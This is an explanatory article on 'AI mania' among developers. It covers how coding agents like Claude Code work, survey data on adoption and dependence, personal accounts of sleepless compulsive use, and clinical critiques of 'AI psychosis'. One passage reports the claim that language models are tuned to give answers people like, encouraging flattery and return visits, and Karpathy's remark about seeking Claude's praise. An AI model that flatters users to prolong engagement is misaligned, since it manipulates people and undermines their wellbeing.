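# "AI mania" among developers: enthusiasm, dependence and how people judge the AI tools they rely on

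## What coding agents do and what it means to be faster with them

"AI mania" is an informal term, not a diagnosis, for intense, hard-to-stop enthusiasm for AI tools. Some programmers use it about themselves, or about colleagues who lose sleep because of their AI tools and would not willingly work without them. Developers half-jokingly use "AI psychosis" to mean much the same thing.

Most AI mania among developers involves coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and test code over many steps on their own. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Employers, researchers and AI companies often ask people who use agents how much they gain from them. Their answers have sometimes differed widely from what researchers measured, though this doesn't mean the gains are imaginary. Understanding a claim like "I'm three times faster" therefore starts with looking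 at what a developer and an agent do in an hour.

### A session with an agent

A session starts with a request in ordinary language, such as an instruction to fix a project's failing tests. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, describes six steps that follow this request. The agent runs the tests to find out which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. After each step, the language model at the centre of the system uses the result to choose the next one. A longer job can take dozens of steps. The agent works through the developer's own terminal, so it can run any command that the developer could.

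The developer can ask for a plan first, and the agent then explores the project and proposes changes without editing the source files. The developer can also make the agent ask before every edit and command. In recent versions of Claude Code, though, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic filter checks most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the agent interrupts the user much less. The developer can still stop the agent with a key press, or type a correction for it to read before its next step. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, which makes edits easy to undo, but these copies can't reverse changes to a remote database or a live website.

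When the agent finishes, it hands the work back to the person. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent working on a "like" button reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that has passed its own checks. A careful developer then reads the changes, clicks the button a few times, notices that the count resets when the page reloads, and writes the next prompt. Others accept the code with little or no reading. Building software by prompting an AI in this way is called vibe coding, a term that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the research so far by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), adopts the programmer Simon Willison's distinction that if a person has reviewed, tested and understood the code, it isn't vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line. Developers use the same agent in both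 ways, so an outsider who hears that someone "uses Claude Code" learns little about how closely anyone looked at the result.

The code completion of 2021 to 2024 left less room for this. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, inserted suggestions into the file where the developer was typing. It used an earlier OpenAI model, also called Codex, which solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt and was too unreliable to be given a whole task. From 2023, according to Michels and colleagues, editors such as Cursor let developers describe a change in words and check it before accepting it, and agents that work across a whole project followed in 2024 and 2025. Developers see each completion where they are typing, but an agent does most of its work out of their sight.

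### How common agents are

By late 2026 coding agents are in common use, although surveys differ widely on how many developers use them. The highest figure comes from *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers conducted between May and July by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including AI tools. It found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Use of Claude Code had risen from 18% of developers in January to about 39%, and use of Codex from 3% to 16%.

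Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) has much lower numbers. The question-and-answer site for programmers surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, and 37% used them daily, up from 14%. It also found that 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely unattended.

The presence of executives, students and academics in Stack Overflow's sample doesn't explain the gap well, because its full-stack developers come out at the same 59%. Timing doesn't explain it well either. Stack Overflow's big annual survey ran from 23 June to 5 August, overlapping with JetBrains', and 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the question used coding assistants or agents, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. That figure should be higher than one for agents alone, since it also counts assistants. The two companies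 also differ on how many people use no AI. The share was 17.2% in the Stack Overflow survey, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, while JetBrains found that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow finds its respondents mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. People who still take their questions to a website may well take fewer of them to an AI. JetBrains sets regional quotas and reweights its answers, partly because its sample includes too many of its own customers, but weighting can't fully correct for the fact that respondents chose to take part. Year-on-year comparisons are unreliable too. In Stack Overflow's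 April poll, the share using no AI technology of any kind rose to 21%, from 14% the year before, while agent use nearly doubled. A change in who answered seems a likelier cause than many developers giving up AI.

The evidence suggests that between half and nine-tenths of developers use an agent every week, and that the share has grown very fast. In the annual Stack Overflow survey, 31% of daily AI users spent at least four hours a day with the tools, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026).

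### Why users find the gain hard to judge

All these people have plenty of experience with their tools, but they lack a comparison. A developer who finishes a feature with an agent doesn't see how long the same feature would have taken by hand, so they have to estimate the time saved from memories of similar tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how they affect work, gives this as a reason to distrust such estimates. In its own trial in early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. A trial can supply the missing comparison by deciding at random which tasks people may use AI for.

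The rhythm of the work probably also makes it harder to judge how long a task took. While an agent runs, its user waits, answers a message or starts a second agent on something else. Those minutes are part of the time the task takes, but they don't feel like effort. In a fuller JetBrains report of November 2026, which IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) summarises in Chinese, 76% of regular AI users said that coding went faster and 48% said that it took less mental energy. Both can be true, but anyone who judges time by effort will take easier work as evidence of faster work, and a survey cannot separate that mistake from a real time saving.

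Agents also quickly produce pages that load and code that passes its tests, so a job can look nearly done before the checking has begun. In the same report, 58% of developers said they needed more time to review what AI had produced, and 42% said they needed more time to correct or rewrite it. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, by the writer Cal Newport, describes a senior engineer who wrote to him in January, newly converted to Claude Code, and guessed that a week's task now took two days. Months later the engineer wrote that features he had built with the agent had twice crashed his company's product, that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again, and that he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand. Newport thinks the industry oversells AI, and this is one man's story (several readers replied that their own agent-built projects run fine). But it shows how an estimate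 can mislead even when the time is measured correctly. Two days may well have been right for producing code that seemed to work, but the estimate didn't account for the later crashes.

### Speed, volume, quality and value

Speed gains are usually expressed as a speedup factor, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A factor above 1 means the task is faster with AI. The engineer's guess, a week of five working days cut to two, gives a factor of 5/2, or 2.5x.

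The same result can be reported as a 20% time saving or a 25% gain in speed, because a task that takes 20% less time has a speedup factor of 1/0.80, or 1.25x. The gap between the two figures widens with larger savings. Taking 80% less time, for example, is a 5x speedup. A task that takes 19% *more* time with AI has a factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84x, so the developer gets through only 84% as much work in the same hours.

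Volume is a separate measure of how much comes out, in lines of code, files changed or tokens (the small chunks of text in which language models read and write). Much of its appeal is that it is easy to count. According to ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？*, a Japanese article on the November report, 51% of technical managers told JetBrains that their organisation tracks how many tokens it uses, while only 28% said it tracks time saved. Fewer managers counted token use among the most useful measures (30%) than time saved (39%), so quite a few organisations seem to be tracking the measure they find less useful.

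The share of code that agents write is also a measure of volume, and a rough one. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers reported that about 47% of their code was written entirely by agents, 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. These shares add up to 112% because people picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. About 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than four-fifths of their code. These percentages don't measure the quality of the code or its value, such as whether anyone needed it.

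Value is the hardest of the four to define precisely, and usually the one an employer cares about. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR defined it loosely as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than it would have been without it. Gains in speed and value can differ widely, even if the developer times everything perfectly.

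For example, suppose a developer works a 40-hour week with an agent. They spend 30 hours on core work that would have taken 36 by hand, and 10 hours on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 84 by hand. The team likes the dashboard but doesn't much need it, and would value it about as much as 8 hours of core work done by hand. Without AI, the developer would have skipped the dashboard and spent all 40 hours on core work.

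| Invented example | Hours with AI | Hours by hand | Worth, in hours of hand-done core work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Dashboard | 10 | 84 | 8 |
| Whole week | 40 | 120 | 44 |

The speedup factor for the week is (36 + 84)/40, or 3x. The value uplift is (36 + 8)/40, or 1.1x. The developer can correctly say that the week's work would have taken three times as long by hand. This misleads only a listener who takes it to mean that the developer did three times as much useful work.

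The dashboard is an example of task substitution, which means moving towards tasks that AI makes quick but that may matter less than the tasks they replace. The agent sped up this developer's core work by 36/30, or 1.2x, so ten more hours of core work would have been worth 12 hours by hand, while the dashboard was worth only 8. The headline speedup for the week would have fallen from 3x to 48/40, or 1.2x, but the work would have been worth more.

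In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that a person takes on only because AI has made it quick and easy. In an update on its experiments, METR (2026) reports that some developers chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, favoring what AI does well, and that some noticed differences in the quality of the finished work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats the time saved on agent-assisted tasks as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people who do such tasks ten times faster are probably not creating ten times the value. Speedup can also understate the benefit when AI makes a more valuable task possible.

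Substitution can also occur within a category of work. METR examines an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises aggregate productivity by around 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%, a 5x speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives roughly 17%. METR argues that the 5x figure is the weak point, because it describes the particular memos and translations that people chose to bring to Claude. It seems unlikely that every memo would go five times faster.

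METR puts limits on how much AI increases the value of someone's work, without measuring value directly, by comparing the speedups on two baskets of tasks. One basket is what a person would do in a day without AI, and the other is what the same person does with it. Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and, without AI, spends an hour on each document and an hour on each pull request (a packaged set of code changes, ready for a colleague to review), completing four of each. AI halves the time for pull requests but doesn't change the time for documents. The old basket would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. With AI, the engineer completes four documents and eight pull requests in a day, which would have taken twelve hours without it, a speedup of 1.5x. The increase in value falls between these two speedups. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests,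 a simple way to represent needing both, the increase is 1.41x.

The range widens quickly as AI gets better at one kind of task. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. The speedup is then 1.67x on the old basket of tasks and 3x on the new one, and the value uplift is 2.24x. So a developer who reports a 3x speedup and a sceptic who insists on 1.67x could both be describing the same work.

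These limits hold only for people who divide their time well, which requires accurate beliefs about how much AI helps with each task. METR concedes that people act on the uplift they perceive, and that this can reverse the order of the measures. This happened to the developer with the dashboard, whose speedup on the old work was 1.2x but whose value uplift was only 1.1x.

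## Developers' own accounts of compulsive use

In *Agent Psychosis*, a post from January 2026, the open-source maintainer Armin Ronacher writes that he stopped sleeping after a friend got him hooked on Claude, and that he spent two months building a large number of tools he then hardly used. Building had become so easy that polishing or using the results felt hard. He describes watching someone at 3am run a tenth agent session while insisting that they had never been more productive, and wonders how often he is that person. In the same post, he still calls agents "a huge productivity boost".

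The friend was Peter Steinberger, an app developer who later created OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs in the background and can handle its user's email, calendar and messages. Around August 2025, Steinberger gave a talk, *Just One More Prompt*, at a London meetup named Claude Code Anonymous, where he introduced himself as a "Claudoholic". He was spending nearly all his waking time with AI agents, and when he texted friends at 4am, they were awake too. After building an app to reach his agents from his phone, he realised that he had given himself better access to his drug. He said the habit had become unhealthy and that he was mostly failing to control it. His only countermeasure so far was a clock in Claude's status line that showed how long he had been going.

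The best-known account is from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then working independently. He said on the No Priors podcast on 20 March 2026 that he was often in a "state of AI psychosis" and had probably not typed a line of code since December. He also described a "claw psychosis" in January, when he spent about a week building an agent to run the lights, heating and cameras in his house.

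Press reports made Karpathy's account more extreme. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*, from April 2026, says he commands agents for 16 hours a day and feels "extremely nervous" when he has tokens left over near the end of the month. In a third-party transcript of No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, the host, Sarah Guo, mentions the 16 hours, recalling something he had once said at the office. Karpathy did say that an unused subscription makes him nervous, but he was "extremely nervous" about not being at the forefront. The difference matters for explaining compulsive use, because a fear of falling behind other people isn't a property of the tool.

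Axios also quotes Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who called his own experience "cyber psychosis". In January he posted that he had stayed up for 19 hours and not slept until 5am. When a founder boasted that his chief technology officer hadn't slept in 36 hours, Tan replied that this was unhealthy and that he was speaking from experience. Quentin Rousseau, the chief technology officer of Rootly, which makes software for handling outages, said he couldn't sleep for months after he switched to agents and that a doctor eventually prescribed him sleep medication.

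Simon Willison, who had programmed for 25 years before AI, spoke more about other people. He said on another podcast that the way people use these tools has elements of gambling and addiction, and that giving up sleep for them is obviously unsustainable. Steve Yegge, a veteran developer who had promoted AI as a way to increase productivity tenfold, wrote about himself in a post titled *The AI Vampire*. According to LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), he called AI coding genuinely addictive, described suddenly falling asleep after long sessions, and regretted helping to set unrealistic standards for the industry.

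Less prominent developers described similar experiences to LeadDev, a software engineering publication. Eren Celebi, a principal engineer at the advertising firm WPP, codes late into the day because he can't get himself to leave the computer, and he stressed that nobody tells him to work late. Doug Sims, a senior engineer at Paramount, said that he had a normal social life until some time last year and that he now spends his weekends on side projects. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) draws on interviews with nearly a dozen professional and amateur developers. One of them, the start-up founder Naz Avo, said he skipped sleep and felt guilty when he closed his laptop. After a couple of months, when friends had begun to complain that he was never available, he made a rule to close it at 6pm. He thought he made noticeably better decisions the next day.

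### The same intensity as pleasure

Many of these people were also having a very good time. Steinberger burned out after selling his company in 2021 and barely touched a computer for three years, but he told the meetup that his spark was back. In January 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter and podcast, counted more than 6,600 commits (saved sets of code changes) from him in a month. By then he described himself as one man "sitting at home having fun".

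Some developers are drawn to AI by a backlog of ideas. A security architect at a semiconductor company, whom LeadDev calls Chuck, had spent his career noticing what was wrong with other people's software without the skill or time to build something better. He said he now had 27 years' worth of ideas and an army of interns to carry them out. He works on them into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car in a far corner of the company car park. Sims compared himself to a child in a sweet shop. Alon Sabi, a backend developer and founder, went to bed late because he was making a game for his family to play together. But he also found that he could now leave his desk, because much of his work is thinking about what to build next, which he does on walks.

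Some of the pleasure comes from getting real results. Karpathy called the work extremely rewarding "because it works". For example, he said that he had tuned a small language model by hand, with two decades of experience as a researcher, and thought it was in good shape. He then left an agent to experiment on it overnight, and the agent found better settings that he had missed.

So a developer can be both happy with AI tools and harmed by them. Rajesh Padmakumaran, who leads an AI practice at the consultancy Genpact, told LeadDev that the developers who enjoy AI coding most are the ones he sees carrying the heaviest mental load. Sabi and Steinberger were both delighted in the summer of 2025, but Sabi could go for a walk, while Steinberger said he was struggling to stop.

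### Why one more prompt is hard to resist

Developers' explanations mostly start with speed. In *Your coding agent is a slot machine*, Wojciech Wentland argues that the satisfaction of a working feature used to come after hours or days of writing and debugging, and that this delay kept people's behaviour in check. Getting stuck also gave them a reason to stop. Bhavin Sheth, another founder who spoke to LeadDev, said that he used to stop when he hit a problem but now keeps moving, so "one more thing" turns into several and it is suddenly the early hours.

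The rewards are also unpredictable. *How Do I Work With This Thing?*, a guide to working with agents, compares a session to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons. A pigeon that gets food after an unpredictable number of pecks keeps pecking long after the food has stopped. An agent sometimes produces exactly what the developer wanted on the first try and sometimes builds the wrong thing. The developer can't predict which will happen, so there is always a chance that the next prompt will work.

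Slot-machine players find a near-miss, such as two cherries and a lemon, more motivating than a clear loss. Agents often produce near-misses too, in the form of code that is right except for one last detail. *The dopamine loop behind every AI prompt* describes an example. The writer had meant to check a single case before taking a break, but the output was almost right, so the writer adjusted the prompt. The next version was better but still not quite right. The writer kept responding for twenty minutes without ever deciding to carry on.

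Waiting for an agent can feel like rest, which makes it easy to start a long evening of prompting. Typing a prompt takes perhaps half a minute, and Karpathy says a demanding job then runs for about 20 minutes. Developers still give the agent part of their attention while it runs. When one agent is busy, Karpathy's instinct is to give another a task, which he called very stressful. Vicki Boykis, an engineer, had what she called a brain fog after one session. She describes taking a friend's suggestion to rewrite parts of the code herself (Boykis, 2026).

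Subscriptions also encourage compulsive use, though to a lesser degree. A typical plan charges a flat fee for a limited amount of use over some period, and the unused part expires. The next prompt therefore costs nothing extra, and stopping early feels like a waste. Avo skipped sleep partly because he hadn't used up his daily limits, and felt he was "leaving potential on the table". Karpathy recognised the feeling from his doctorate, when he got nervous if his graphics processors sat idle.

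Ronacher, Yegge and several others attribute this compulsive use to dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in learning from rewards. They are describing how a session feels, and no one measured their dopamine.

### How far the gambling comparison goes

Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, who works at an AI company and uses AI daily, develops the comparison most fully. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) starts from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, or full absorption in an activity. Flow depends on skills that match the challenge and clear signs of how well one is doing. Gambling researchers call a similar absorption without those conditions "dark flow".

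Modern slot machines produce it partly through losses disguised as wins. A player who bets 20 cents across many lines and gets 15 cents back has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays its winning sounds, and Thomas reports research in which players' bodies responded much as they do to a real win. She thinks vibe coding works similarly. Pages of new code and a visibly busy agent feel like progress, and the developer may not find out for weeks that the code has hidden bugs or is too complicated to change. She adds that users overestimate their control, because they choose between options the model has proposed and end up on paths they wouldn't have taken alone. Her main example is Ronacher, who felt great about tools he later found he didn't use.

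Unlike the simpler slot-machine comparison, this explains how an experienced person could feel productive for two months and be wrong. It applies best to code that nobody reads, since a developer who reviews and tests each change gets fairly clear signs of how things are going, just more slowly. The 15 cents is also a disguised loss, whereas a half-working feature may turn out to be worth a great deal or nothing, and nobody knows which when it first appears.

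Gambling also has a fixed house edge, whereas the odds that a prompt will succeed can change during a session. A slot machine that pays back 90% of what people stake will take $10, on average, from anyone who makes a hundred $1 bets, however skilled or rested they are. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a prompt takes ten minutes of attention and has a 30% chance of finishing a feature worth an hour of work. It returns 18 minutes of work on average, so sending it is sensible. By 2am the easy parts are done and the developer's instructions have become vague, so the chance falls to 10% and the average return to 6 minutes. The developer may not notice the change, because even at the better odds five prompts in a row will fail about one time in six. A long session can therefore be mostly worthwhile even if the last three hours are wasted.

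Near-misses in coding also differ from those on a slot machine, where two cherries and a lemon don't help predict the next spin. Code that fails one test out of twenty is often close to working, and the error message helps with the next attempt. Sending one more prompt is therefore often the right decision, which may be why developers find the habit so hard to judge in themselves.

The comparison is more convincing about skill. Csikszentmihalyi wrote about roulette players who build elaborate systems because they believe skill matters. Skill does matter with agents, but Karpathy said that even when they fail, it feels like a "skill issue", as if he hadn't written good enough instructions or found the right memory tool. That may often be correct. But someone who blames every failure on their own technique can't discover that the tool is unable to do the job, and always has a reason to try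 again.

Rousseau says that the tools are designed to be addictive. Thomas says that developers of language models tune them to give answers people like, which encourages flattery and return visits. Karpathy said that he found himself trying to earn Claude's praise, which he thought was really weird. None of this is evidence that a company set out to lengthen coding sessions. Unlike a casino, which profits from every extra spin, a company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra prompt, and Ronacher thinks current prices are almost certainly subsidised. A company that charges by the token has an interest closer to the casino's.

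*Just one more prompt*, a newsletter post on the same theme, argues that agents are harder to walk away from than slot machines partly because the "reward isn't just a number" but a working feature that the developer made. The same difference is equally a reason to doubt that the two are the same problem, because someone who stays up to finish something useful has something to show for the lost sleep.

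### The compulsive programmer of 1976

Programmers behaved like this long before agents existed. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote about them in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a 1975 essay that became a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The chapter describes bright, dishevelled young men who work at the computer for twenty or thirty hours at a time, have food brought to them, and sleep on cots near the machine. Weizenbaum compares their attention to that of a gambler watching the rolling dice.

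Weizenbaum distinguished compulsive programmers from people who just work hard. A professional wants to solve a problem, thinks away from the computer, and moves on when the program is finished. A compulsive programmer treats the problem mainly as a chance to interact with the computer. He takes on vast projects with vague aims, such as a system to help experts write other systems, and rarely documents what he has built. He is most excited when hunting a bug. If his time at the console is running out, he makes one rash change after another, "always pleading for just another minute", and can wreck weeks of work. When he fixes the bug, his elation is brief, and he starts adding new features, which break something else.

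Much of this also appears in the accounts from 2025 and 2026, including the rationed access that makes each remaining minute feel precious. Weizenbaum's programmers binged on machines that were far slower to use, which counts against Wentland's claim that slow feedback used to prevent binges. Quick rewards may make the habit easier to acquire, or spread it to more people, but they can't be necessary for it.

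Developers' accounts of using AI differ from Weizenbaum's description of compulsive programming. His compulsive programmer was usually a superb technician who knew every detail of his machine and was thrilled by mastering something he had made himself. Celebi told LeadDev that when Claude uses a code library he doesn't know, he can no longer debug his own program and chases the AI for answers like a junior engineer asking a senior one. Agents have also made the habit possible for people who couldn't program at all. Weizenbaum was writing a critique of how technologists think, based on what he had seen in computer centres, and didn't count how many programmers were like this.

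People have since recognised themselves in Weizenbaum's description. In *Computers and Gambling* (2012), a blogger who had worked at a computer for many years cited his comparison and admitted to a problem like a compulsive gambler's, though the damage was mostly distraction and wasted time.

### How "AI psychosis" became slang

The phrase "AI psychosis" first referred to something much more serious. By August 2025, journalists and some clinicians were using it for cases in which people developed or deepened delusions while talking to chatbots. Ashleigh Golden, who teaches psychiatry at Stanford, told The Washington Post that the term wasn't in any diagnostic manual, but that people had coined it in response to a real and worrying pattern (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) later reported the clinical case of a 26-year-old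 woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional during immersive use of a chatbot. She had also been taking stimulants, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

By January 2026 programmers had borrowed the word, with different meanings. Tan used his version for sleepless work, and Karpathy used his for being overwhelmed by how much was suddenly possible. Ronacher stayed closer to the original meaning. He worried that people who form attachments to their agents and spend time only with other enthusiasts become ever more convinced that what they are building makes sense, until an outsider looks at it.

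Both meanings of "AI psychosis" are also in use at the same time. *Spitting out the agentic kool aid*, an essay on the psychological risks of agents, quotes Steinberger as saying that, judging by the stream of messages he gets, AI psychosis "is a thing" and people need to take it seriously. He may well have meant the delusions, but a reader who knows only the slang would think he meant late nights.

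### What clinicians make of the term

Clinicians object to the phrase "AI psychosis" even for chatbot users. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the standard definition of psychosis requires at least one of four types of symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour and disorganised speech. The psychosis researcher James MacCabe argues that AI appears to affect only delusions. He called the term a misnomer and preferred "AI delusional disorder" in an interview that Garson shared on the American Dialect Society's mailing list (*AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*).

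The psychiatrist John Torous objects instead that the term has no clear meaning. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he distinguished cases in which the chatbot worsens a patient's existing symptoms, helps develop a story that pushes the user towards risky acts, or becomes the subject of the delusion. He also said that the wave of patients many clinicians expected had not arrived. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that researchers don't yet know whether these delusions are a new phenomenon or a new outlet for existing tendencies.

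The developers' accounts fit the definition of psychosis much less closely than the chatbot cases do. None of the developers named here reports hallucinations or disorganised speech. Ronacher comes closest to a false belief, but delusions are fixed beliefs, and he changed his mind when he noticed he wasn't using his tools.

"Mania" fits a little better, but still not well. Psychiatrists diagnose a manic episode when a person's mood and energy are abnormally high for most of the day over about a week or longer, alongside symptoms such as racing thoughts, grandiose plans and a reduced need for sleep. The developers describe plenty of energy and some grand plans. But people in a manic episode typically feel rested after a few hours' sleep, and these developers didn't. Sheth couldn't concentrate the next day, Chuck naps in his car, Yegge falls asleep without warning, and Rousseau wanted to sleep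 and couldn't. Manic episodes also don't usually end the way Avo's late nights did, with a rule about his laptop.

Behavioural addiction is the closest of the three. Under the World Health Organization's definition, for example, a person with gaming disorder loses control over playing, puts it ahead of other parts of life and continues despite harm. The harm must be significant, and the pattern normally lasts at least a year. Steinberger's struggle to stop and Sims's lost weekends resemble the first two criteria, but Ronacher and Avo each describe a period of only about two months. No diagnostic manual lists an addiction to coding agents.

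The psychiatrist Hector Colon-Rivera, in *Assessing and Treating Digital Behavioral Addictions* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), groups reliance on AI with gaming and online gambling as an emerging behavioural addiction. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises New York Times interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, some of whom treat patients' chatbot use as they would an addiction. Neither report is about programmers, and someone who depends on a chatbot for company probably has a different problem from someone who can't stop shipping features. The American Psychological Association advises limiting AI use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, work or social life, which doesn't require a diagnosis. By that standard, most of the developers quoted here had a problem for a while.

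### What personal accounts can establish

Many developers have described compulsive use, and even one honest account is enough to establish that the experience exists. The accounts come mainly from people who like the tools, some of whom profit from them, so hostility to AI can't explain them. They also suggest causes specific enough to test. If expiring quotas keep people up, for instance, use should rise just before an allowance resets. If the lack of pauses keeps them up, an agent that enforces a break after two hours should reduce the total time people spend using it that night.

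The accounts are less independent than they look. Steinberger got Ronacher hooked, Karpathy told No Priors that "you want to be Peter Steinberger", and Thomas built her argument on Ronacher's post. *Just one more prompt* also includes Rousseau's slot-machine remark to Axios. Some developers who compare their evenings to a slot machine probably noticed the resemblance themselves, and others probably read the comparison elsewhere.

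These accounts can't show how common compulsive use is. Developers who use agents only during working hours don't tend to give talks about it, and reporters writing about lost sleep look for developers who have had that problem. Even if only one user in a thousand had these symptoms, a million users would include a thousand people who could describe them.

These accounts also can't show how much of the compulsion was due to the agent rather than to other things happening at the time. The models improved sharply around December 2025, AI start-ups were boasting of 80-hour weeks, and Chuck felt that he was racing others who would have his ideas within months. Temperament matters too. Steinberger says that he has always worked in intense waves and that he started his last company the same way. Rousseau thinks founders are more prone to this by default, and people who already work through the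 night may be among the first to try a new tool and the most likely to write about it. Avo's 6pm rule is the closest to an experiment in these accounts, but it gave him more sleep, more time with friends and less time with Claude all at once, so he can't know which of them helped.

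## Surveys of dependence, fatigue and trust

Unlike personal accounts, surveys can estimate how common compulsive use is, but only if their questions separate four things. Developers may like a tool, meaning they enjoy it or think it's worth having. They may rely on it, so their work would go worse without it. They may be unable to stop, and keep using it after deciding not to. Or it may harm them, for example by making them lose sleep. One of these doesn't imply the others, just as most office workers rely on email but few love it or stay up late for it.

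### The Coddy survey

Coddy Tech, an online platform that teaches coding, ran the most direct survey of compulsion. In July 2026, it surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least once a week, recruiting them through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two services that pay people to take part in research. *The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026) reports that 80% of them said their AI use had felt more like dependence than an advantage.

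That figure counts everyone who had felt this way at least once. Some 59% felt it often or sometimes, so for about a fifth of the sample it was rare. The comparison is also odd, because dependence and advantage aren't opposites. A developer who gets far more done with an agent and would struggle without it has both. "Dependence" could mean ordinary reliance or a loss of control, and Coddy's report doesn't include the questionnaire, so readers can't check how the question was worded.

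Coddy's other questions are easier to classify.

| Coddy's finding | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Said the rewards outweigh the toll | 61% | Liking |
| Would feel uncomfortable if AI tools disappeared tomorrow | 67% | Relying |
| Would give up AI coding tools for a month | 17% | Relying |
| Kept coding with AI after hours when they had planned to stop | 43% | Being unable to stop |
| Wished they could cut back | 25% | Unease about their use, which may or may not mean being unable to stop |
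| Put off sleep to keep going | 32% | Harm, if it happens often |
| Said that AI had strained a relationship or friendship | 16% | Harm |

The 43% is the best evidence of people being unable to stop, because it compares what developers did with what they had intended. But Spektor doesn't say how often they did it, and someone who stayed an extra ten minutes once might count. The report also compares the 17% with the 42% who would give up social media for a month and the 21% who would give up video games. People don't usually need video games to do their jobs, so this comparison is weak evidence of addiction.

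Coddy classified 41% of its respondents as "Hooked" because they reported at least three of four signs of compulsive use. The signs included losing track of time, which also happens to people who are enjoying their work. The Hooked group was much more likely than the others to find it hard to disconnect from work (60% against 20%) and to credit AI with a raise (29% against 5%). Compulsive use may have helped some of them get raises, or ambitious people may be more likely both to work late and to get raises.

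Developers who used AI for 20 or more hours a week were 51% more likely than lighter users to report burnout. The report doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 10% for lighter users and 15% for heavier users, or 40% and 60%. A heavy workload could cause both the AI use and the burnout. News Anyway misreported the result as 51% of developers saying that heavy use made them more likely to burn out.

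With 305 people, chance alone can move a result by five or six points in either direction, which hardly affects the main findings but matters a lot for comparisons between tools. Among Codex users, 62% had kept going after hours when they meant to stop, compared with 40% of Claude Code users, but the report doesn't say how many people used Codex. If 50 did, the margin of error for their figure would be about 13 points in either direction. Also, 35% named Claude Code as the hardest tool to put down, but a popular tool will get more votes than an obscure one even if both are equally hard to put down.

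Coddy stands to gain from the finding that 38% of developers felt their coding skills had slipped, because its report ends by recommending its own lessons to anyone rethinking their AI habits. This is a reason to distrust its choice of headline more than its numbers, since it also published the 61% and the 25%. The headline could have been that a quarter of weekly users wish they could cut back, which is just as accurate and a better indication of how many people think they have a problem.

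### Rising use and falling trust

Stack Overflow's annual surveys are far larger, but they have mostly asked about use, opinions and trust. The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Respondents to both the 2025 and 2026 surveys were self-selected.

Stack Overflow (2025) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. The share with a favourable view of using them fell from more than 70% to 60%. Favourability measures how much people like the tools, while daily use, reported by 47%, gives a rough idea of how much they rely on them. A possible harm is that 20% said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. None of the AI questions covered whether people could stop using the tools.

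In Stack Overflow's survey, 33% of developers trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work, 3.1% highly and 29.6% somewhat. Another 46% distrusted it, and the remaining fifth presumably gave a neutral answer. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) gives the matching trust figure for 2024 as 43%. Press reports disagree about the total. News Anyway prints both 33% and 29%, and attributes the 29% to Stack Overflow's blog. The lower figure is probably the "somewhat trust" answer alone, with the decimal cut off rather than rounded up.

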